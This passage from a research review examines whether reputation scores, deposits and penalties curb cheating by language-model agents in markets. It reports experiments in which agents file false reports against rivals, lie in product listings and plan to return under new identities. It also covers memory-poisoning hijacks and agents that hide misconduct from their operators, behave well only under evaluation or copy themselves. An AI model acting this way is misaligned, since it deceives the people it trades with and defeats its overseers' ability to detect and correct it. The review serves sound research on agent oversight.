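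- *Use a median or trimmed average and cap each reviewer's influence.* This stops the −155,000 attack. But the average rated agent on Base has only 4.3 ratings, so five fake reviewers could usually control the median for about 1.4 cents.
- *Require evidence of a payment or a task.* An operator could pay its own agent and get the money back, losing only the fees. eBay had the same problem with sham sales.
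- *Make influence more expensive as the stakes rise.* Reviewers could put up a deposit and lose it after a successful dispute, but somebody then has to judge the dispute. Weighting ratings by the money paid avoids the need for a judge, but an operator could send the same dollar round in circles.
- *Cap the influence of each funder.* This would catch lazy attackers, but it would also penalise honest users of the same exchange.

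Together these changes would still help a lot, since at present a manipulator needs neither money nor care.

### Limiting losses with AgentValve

In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) replace the global score with a limit on how much an agent can pay a supplier. The limit is based on the same idea as the max-flow scores in the section on file sharing, with trust measured in money.

Suppose E wants to pay C $5. E has never dealt with C, but trusts B for at least $5, and B trusts C for at least $5. The program lets the payment through and reserves $5 of trust on both links, so that no other payment can rely on it at the same time. What happens next depends on E's feedback:

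- If E is satisfied, the reserved trust becomes available again, and E now also trusts C directly for $5.
- If E is neutral or doesn't respond in time, the reserved trust becomes available again and nothing else changes.
- If E complains, the $5 of trust disappears from both links.

If honest agents trust members of a dishonest group with a total of $20, they can't have more than $20 at risk with that group at any moment. As with max-flow scores, fake members can't raise this limit by praising one another.

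A new supplier has no links, so it can buy one from a "trust root", an agent assumed to be honest. The supplier pays a non-refundable fee of, say, $10 and gets $10 of trust, so a newcomer who plans to cheat can't steal more than the fee through this link. But someone has to choose honest roots, just as someone has to choose EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the limit on a network built from Ethereum transactions and on artificial networks. The possible loss did not change with up to 10,000 Sybils, but it grew 10,000-fold under two simpler rules that based the spending limit on total ratings or total sales. This result follows from the design, so the test mainly shows that the program works as intended.

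The tests of how many honest payments get through are more informative. The Ethereum network had 1,055 members and few links. Of 100 sample payments, AgentValve allowed 13 under its tightest limits on routes and 50 under its loosest. No route could have carried 44 of them under any settings. In the denser artificial networks, with up to 8,192 members, AgentValve allowed nearly all payments if a route could use several paths of up to ten links. It would therefore block much of the trade in a young market, where buyers know least about sellers.

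It is also expensive for small jobs. Sending a payment over a direct link costs $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, which is 10% to 50% of the average agent payment. The most complicated route in the tests would cost about $0.70 to $3.40. Direct links should be common, though, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data went to someone the sender had already paid.

A malicious buyer can try to destroy trust between honest agents by complaining about good work. Zhang and colleagues prove that the damage can't exceed the attackers' total payments to honest agents, multiplied by one less than the maximum number of links in a path. If paths can have at most six links, $10 of payments could destroy at most $50 of trust.

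The $20 limit in the example applies at any one moment, but a dishonest group can cost other people more than that over time. A supplier that does an honest $100 job gains $100 of direct trust from a satisfied client and can then cheat that client on the next job. If delivering that job would cost $90, the supplier gains an extra $90 by cheating. AgentValve limits the gain from cheating, G, but the supplier has no stake to forfeit, and losing trust deters it only if its future sales are worth enough. Zhang and colleagues also point out that if the client doesn't notice a fault before the deadline, the trust remains intact and the supplier can repeat the fraud.

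### Stakes and marketplaces in 2026

The validation registry was meant to bring stakes into the system, but it was not live by mid-2026. QuickNode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026), last updated on 26 April, lists it only on test networks, while developers finished the secure-hardware part. Xiong and colleagues also found no working deployment on the three main networks. When the standard's official code repository added the 0G network in June, 0G Labs (2026) announced only the other two registries. It is unclear whether validation launched later in the year.

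Even a working validation registry wouldn't slash agents' deposits, because it only stores a checker's verdict as a number from 0 to 100. The standard leaves rewards and penalties to the checking service. ERC-8294, proposed in June 2026, would let a client request a verdict from several independent operators at once. It doesn't prescribe penalties either, according to 林 (2026) in *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*. A checking service could take deposits under its own rules, but there is no clear evidence that any service was slashing agents registered under ERC-8004 by late 2026.

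Marketplaces and other services have built their own protections. Helixa, which scores agents on Base, calculates its own score instead of using the raw average. QuickNode's website for browsing agents leaves out revoked ratings, values outside 0 to 100 and tags that don't look like scores. ASPERN offers checks on who has paid an agent and whether they came back. This record is harder to fake than praise, but operators can still fake it by paying themselves. Other platforms use ERC-8004 mainly as a directory. For example, one account associated with Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and transferred nearly all of them to separate addresses.

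As on Evolution, escrow protects a client more directly than any of these scores does. ACP's escrow works even if the supplier has just registered and bought all its ratings. However, the client then depends on the evaluator, who must recognise bad work and be harder to bribe than a reviewer.

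## Language-model agents: whether sanctions change what they do

The calculations in earlier sections assume that a participant compares what it would gain by cheating with what it would lose, but a language model may not do this. Its actions come from its training and the text it is given, so a fine that never appears in that text can't affect its choice. Even if the agent itself doesn't respond to the threat of a penalty, penalties may still help by removing a bad agent from the market or by giving its operator (the person or firm that runs it) a reason to fix it.

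### Letting agents report one another

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, had agents police one another in three simulated competitions:

- *Marketing*: 16 to 64 agents post adverts, and 64 simulated users vote for their favourites.
- *Chatbots*: 16 to 64 agents compete in pairs to answer the same request, and five simulated users pick the better answer.
- *Fishing*: 4 to 20 agents each take up to 100 fish per round from a shared lake. If the stock falls below 100, fishing ends for everyone.

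Each competition lasted up to 15 rounds and had written rules, such as a ban on deceptive adverts. Agents could report rule-breakers, and any agent the system removed earned nothing from then on. Ye and Steinhardt ran every setting with eight random seeds.

Half the agents in each run were bad. All the agents used the model Qwen3-Next-80B, but the researchers had trained the bad ones on insecure code and bad advice unrelated to the competitions. In other versions, the researchers instead prompted the bad agents to win at all costs and sometimes suggested misusing the reports.

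At first, the system removed any agent that was reported. The specially trained bad agents broke the rules far more often than the good ones, even though their prompts told them to obey. In marketing and chatbots, they also filed many false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. In fishing, their reports were mostly accurate. This makes sense because a rival that overfishes leaves fewer fish for everyone else, while in the other two games an agent gains from eliminating any rival. Agents prompted to win by any means were less selective about whom they reported, and their false reports got most fishers removed within three rounds.

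### Why the penalty for false reports should grow

The obvious fix is to check each report before acting on it. Ye and Steinhardt did this with a very small language model, and it helped in all 12 combinations of competition and type of bad agent. But reporters still lost nothing by filing false reports. Removing any reporter whose report failed the check solved that problem, though it also removed honest agents that had made one mistake.

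Their better solution gives each reporter a reputation:

**ρ = (2 + v)/(3 + v + φ)**

Here v is the number of reports that passed the check, and φ is a penalty that depends on f, the number that failed. A new agent starts at 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the system checks the target once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a worse record needs others to report the same target. There are three versions of the penalty:

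- *Symmetric*: φ = f, so a false report counts as much as an accurate one.
- *Fixed asymmetric*: φ = 3f, so every false report counts three times as much.
- *Escalating*: φ = 3(1 + 2 + … + f) = 3f(f + 1)/2, so each false report counts more than the last.

An attacker can try to offset its false reports with accurate ones. Keeping ρ at 2/3 or above requires v to be at least 2φ. For f false reports, that means 2f accurate reports under the symmetric rule, 6f under the fixed asymmetric rule and 3f(f + 1) under the escalating rule. With escalation, the first false report requires six accurate ones, the second another 12 and the third another 18.

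| Total reports the attacker files | Most false reports, symmetric | Fixed asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| 300 | 100 | 42 | 9 |
| 1,200 | 400 | 171 | 19 |

Each row has four times as many reports as the one above. The attacker can make about four times as many false reports under the first two rules, but only about twice as many under escalation. For a large total N, the limits are roughly N/3, N/7 and √(N/3).

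Escalation also penalises honest reporters for occasional mistakes. Suppose an honest agent is wrong one time in ten. After 30 reports it has made 27 accurate ones, but its three mistakes require 36 accurate reports, so it can no longer trigger a check alone, and its reputation keeps falling as it continues to report. This may not matter much over fifteen rounds. A permanent market would probably have to let old mistakes expire, as eBay did with old ratings.

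The rule also assumes that new names are hard to get. An attacker that can register again gets a reputation of 2/3 each time and can file one false report under each name.

The next table compares five rules in the runs with specially trained bad agents. A score of 1 means the rule did no better than chance at removing bad agents while sparing good ones, and a higher score means it did better.

| Rule | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
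|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Symmetric reputation | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalation came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is a sensible choice for a market where the kind of attacker is unknown. The exact scores are less reliable. In a test with half as many seeds, the same escalating rule scored 3.40 in marketing instead of 2.76.

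These scores show which agents the system removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent behave better. The reputation penalty could hardly have deterred any agent. Agents saw a list of banned agents but got no direct feedback on whose reports had passed the check, and an agent that didn't know its reputation had fallen had no reason to become more careful.

### Lower ratings and lost sales

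A better test of deterrence has to show agents the penalty and separate its effect from the effect of the words that describe it. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. In the study, language models wrote competing product listings. They could make a product more attractive by inventing features, such as waterproofing, but buyers who felt misled sometimes complained. Complaints lowered a merchant's rating, which reduced its sales.

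The rating rule doesn't penalise sellers for complaints up to the level that an honest seller would get by mistake. Above that level, a complaint lowers a top-rated seller's reputation 4.6 times as much as a bottom-rated seller's, because buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty.

Honesty instructions alone did little. Across six wordings, 43% to 93% of the features merchants added were still false. The researchers then compared four groups of 30 merchants each over six rounds, and repeated the comparison in 30 simulated markets for each of four models (Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash).

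| Do lies lower the rating? | Extra text | Effect on the share of false features |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | A generic note | Almost none |
| Yes | The same generic note | Almost none |
| Yes | After each fall in the rating, a note to reconsider what may have caused it | Down by 17 to 62 percentage points |

The important result is in the third row, where the merchants were losing reputation and sales and could see their ratings, but went on lying as before. They changed only when a note that didn't mention honesty told them to think about why their rating had fallen.

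Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, since merchants that could lie without penalty went on lying. But those merchants never got the same note, because their ratings never fell. When the researchers showed a version of the note in every round, merchants became honest even if they were not penalised for lying. So the note's wording may explain most of the change, with the penalty determining when merchants saw it. However, a standing hint that lies reduce ratings and sales left about half of the added features false, even with the penalty in force, which counts against this explanation.

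*Law in Silico* (2025) reports that a prompt's description of the likely consequences can change the amount of crime in a simulation without any actual punishment. Crime rose sharply when the prompt said that people rarely got into trouble for an offence, and fell to zero when it said that serious consequences were likely.

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of model-run firms that could raise their profits by dividing up a market. Half of the 90 runs without any rules ended in severe collusion. Banning collusion in the prompt did not reliably reduce it, but a system that detected signs of collusion and imposed penalties cut severe collusion to 5.6% of runs. The runs covered six combinations of models, so the result isn't specific to one model. However, the firms facing penalties also worked under published rules and sanctions, so the experiment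 doesn't separate the effect of the penalties from the effect of describing them.

### A forfeitable deposit

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a stake. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A seller earned $4 on an honest high-quality item and $6 by passing off a cheap one as high-quality. In one version of the market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a guarantee backed by $8, which a cheated buyer could claim by paying $1 to challenge the sale. The researchers ran each version five times.

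By the deterrence condition, the extra $2 from cheating on a guaranteed item isn't worth it if buyers challenge more than a quarter of fakes. The average number of fakes per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' profits and buyers' gains both rose.

The payoffs don't fully explain what looks like a clear success for deposits. Buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, whatever its rating. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have sold only fakes in both versions, without offering the guarantee in the second. With ratings alone, about 87% of sales were honest, even though honesty cost the sellers money. The guarantee made sellers more honest still, although they could have avoided its penalty by not offering it.

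Other text in the prompts also had a large effect. When sellers could exchange messages and their prompts included stories of financial pressure, fakes in the ratings-only market fell to between 7 and 10 per run, fewer than in the market with a deposit but no messages. Under the threat of a price war, adding the deposit made little difference.

The sellers could still reason about when cheating would be profitable. In the ratings-only market, all of them said they planned to exploit the final rounds, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. These plans are a reason to design for the worst case, even if the agents don't always carry them out.

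### Agents that fail to punish

Reputation deters a seller only if others act on it, and model agents often do so poorly. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which GPT-5.1 sellers diagnosed and fixed problems that customers couldn't assess themselves. Each market had four sellers and four customers and ran for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. Customers could recognise a seller from one round to the next in only some of the markets.

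Making sellers recognisable reduced the share that intended to give an inadequate treatment by about 6 percentage points when their prompt set no goal, but had almost no effect when it told them to maximise their own payoff. Replacing that instruction with one to care only about fairness nearly eliminated inadequate treatment, whether or not sellers were recognisable.

These sellers faced hardly any penalty, so their behaviour may not show that they ignore penalties. Customers chose mainly on price and kept returning to cheap sellers despite losing money, so L in the deterrence condition was close to zero. When sellers were told to maximise their own payoff, customers even earned less if they could recognise sellers ($55 per market) than if they could not ($160).

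Older models made little use of punishment when it was available. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents contributed to a common pool over 15 rounds and could pay one token to take three from another agent. People in a similar experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while no model punished as often as it rewarded. Llama-3.3-70B contributed generously with little punishment, but 69% of o1-mini agents contributed little or nothing.

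RepuNet, by contrast, prompts agents to care about reputation at every step. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, ask agents to rate their partners, pass on gossip, cut off those they distrust and write down how others probably see them. In all three games they tried, cooperation survived with this system and collapsed without it. Because of the constant prompting, these results don't show that lost business alone would sustain cooperation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) also objects that RepuNet depends on including some altruistic agents from the start.

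In a simulated town of Grok agents, punishment did not stop the main offender. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, let agents steal, fight and burn down buildings, and sanctioned them when somebody reported and proved a crime. In one of their studies, a single agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time from a sanction to that agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Criminals also retaliated against the agents who had reported them.

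Better evidence may have had some effect on the others. A signed record of every action raised the share of reports that led to proof from 42% to 92%. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. The system that blocked crimes before they happened worked every time, but its design guaranteed this, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped to develop it. The main offender's prompt had pushed it towards crime, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents without such instructions.

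### Is there a lasting agent to punish?

Hu and colleagues argue that these failures are to be expected. In their view, reputation was made for people, who have one body, remember being punished and can't easily become someone else. They argue that a language-model agent lacks four things that reputation needs:

- *A boundary.* An agent is a model combined with a prompt, tools and stored memory. Its operator can replace any of these while keeping the name and the ratings.
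- *Consistency.* A new prompt can turn the same model into a very different character, and even ordinary conversations can make its behaviour drift.
- *Persistence.* Experience doesn't change the model's weights while it is in use. A lesson lasts only as long as the text that records it.
- *Uniqueness.* Anyone with access to an agent can copy it at almost no cost, so deleting a punished copy achieves little.

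They compare this to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has several distinct identities with gaps in memory between them. Courts have never settled how to assign responsibility in such cases, and an agent doesn't even have a single body to hold responsible.

In the merchant experiment, merchants without stored memory became honest when their rating fell and started lying again once it recovered. When the system kept the lesson in their prompts, they stayed honest. So an agent can keep a lesson only in a file that its operator can delete.

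The first two points are less damaging than they seem, because customers still learn something from the reputation of a restaurant that changes cooks or a company that changes owners. Hu and colleagues answer that a company's reputation works because the people behind it lose money or jobs when that reputation suffers. They propose tying each record to an exact configuration, so that any change to the model, prompt, tools or memory resets the record. This would stop an operator from earning good ratings with an expensive model and then switching to a cheap one. It would also penalise an operator who repairs a faulty agent, since the repair would erase the agent's good ratings too.

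### Punishing the operator instead

If a company's reputation works through the people behind it, an agent's could work through its operator. The deterrence condition doesn't require the agent itself to fear a loss. The operator owns the stake, receives the income, and can change the prompt, retrain the model or replace it. Erlei and Meub's results show that an operator can sometimes achieve a lot with one sentence in the prompt.

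A stake can give even an operator who never intends to cheat a reason to prevent bad work. In the running example, suppose an agent spends the usual 90 on a job but sometimes botches it. The operator earns 10 per job and loses an expected 0.8 × 120 = 96 of its stake for each botched one. If the agent botches more than about 10% of its jobs, the operator loses money and should fix the agent or withdraw it. The stake works like a warranty, even if the agent doesn't know it exists.

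Hu and colleagues accept that operators can bear the consequences today. They also concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, though they consider this economic regulation rather than reputation. They object that responsibility will weaken as agents delegate to other agents, until operators take the blame for actions they could neither understand nor control. This could already happen in three situations.

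Penalizing an operator doesn't deter someone who hijacks its agent. Hu and colleagues cite an attack that planted false memories in agents with 98% success, using only ordinary queries. If a hijacker takes a client's payment, the operator faces an expected penalty of 0.8 × (120 + 190) = 248 and the hijacker loses nothing. The penalty does give the operator a reason to pay for security. If hijackings affect one job in a thousand, preventing them is worth about 0.25 per job to the operator. A good record makes the agent a more attractive target, because clients trust it with more money.

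Another is when the operator can't predict what the agent will do. Someone who trained a model on bad medical advice would probably not expect it to file false reports against rival advertisers. The merchants kept lying despite six kinds of honesty instruction, so even an operator who sees the problem may not be able to correct it with a prompt. A larger penalty can lead operators to test their agents more, give those agents less money to handle or leave the market, but it doesn't give them a way to know which agent is safe. Ethereum operators who ran two copies of a validator without realising it had a similar problem.

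The hardest case is an agent whose goals differ from its operator's. The operator can threaten to replace it, but an agent that wants to avoid replacement can hide its misconduct instead of stopping. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which models behaved well during evaluation but differently when monitoring was weaker. An agent like this lowers the detection probability p for both its operator and the market, so even an operator willing to punish misconduct may never learn of it.

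Some agents may eventually have no operator. Hu and colleagues describe programs that already control their own digital wallets and make copies of themselves. A market could exclude ownerless agents by requiring every agent to have a verified owner. If it doesn't, a stake can still stop an ownerless agent that doesn't care about losses, because the agent can lose money until it can't afford another deposit. This requires a larger stake than deterring an agent that does care about losses. In the running example, the agent gains 100 each time it cheats and forfeits 96 on average, so it could keep cheating forever. It would run out of money only if the stake were above 125.
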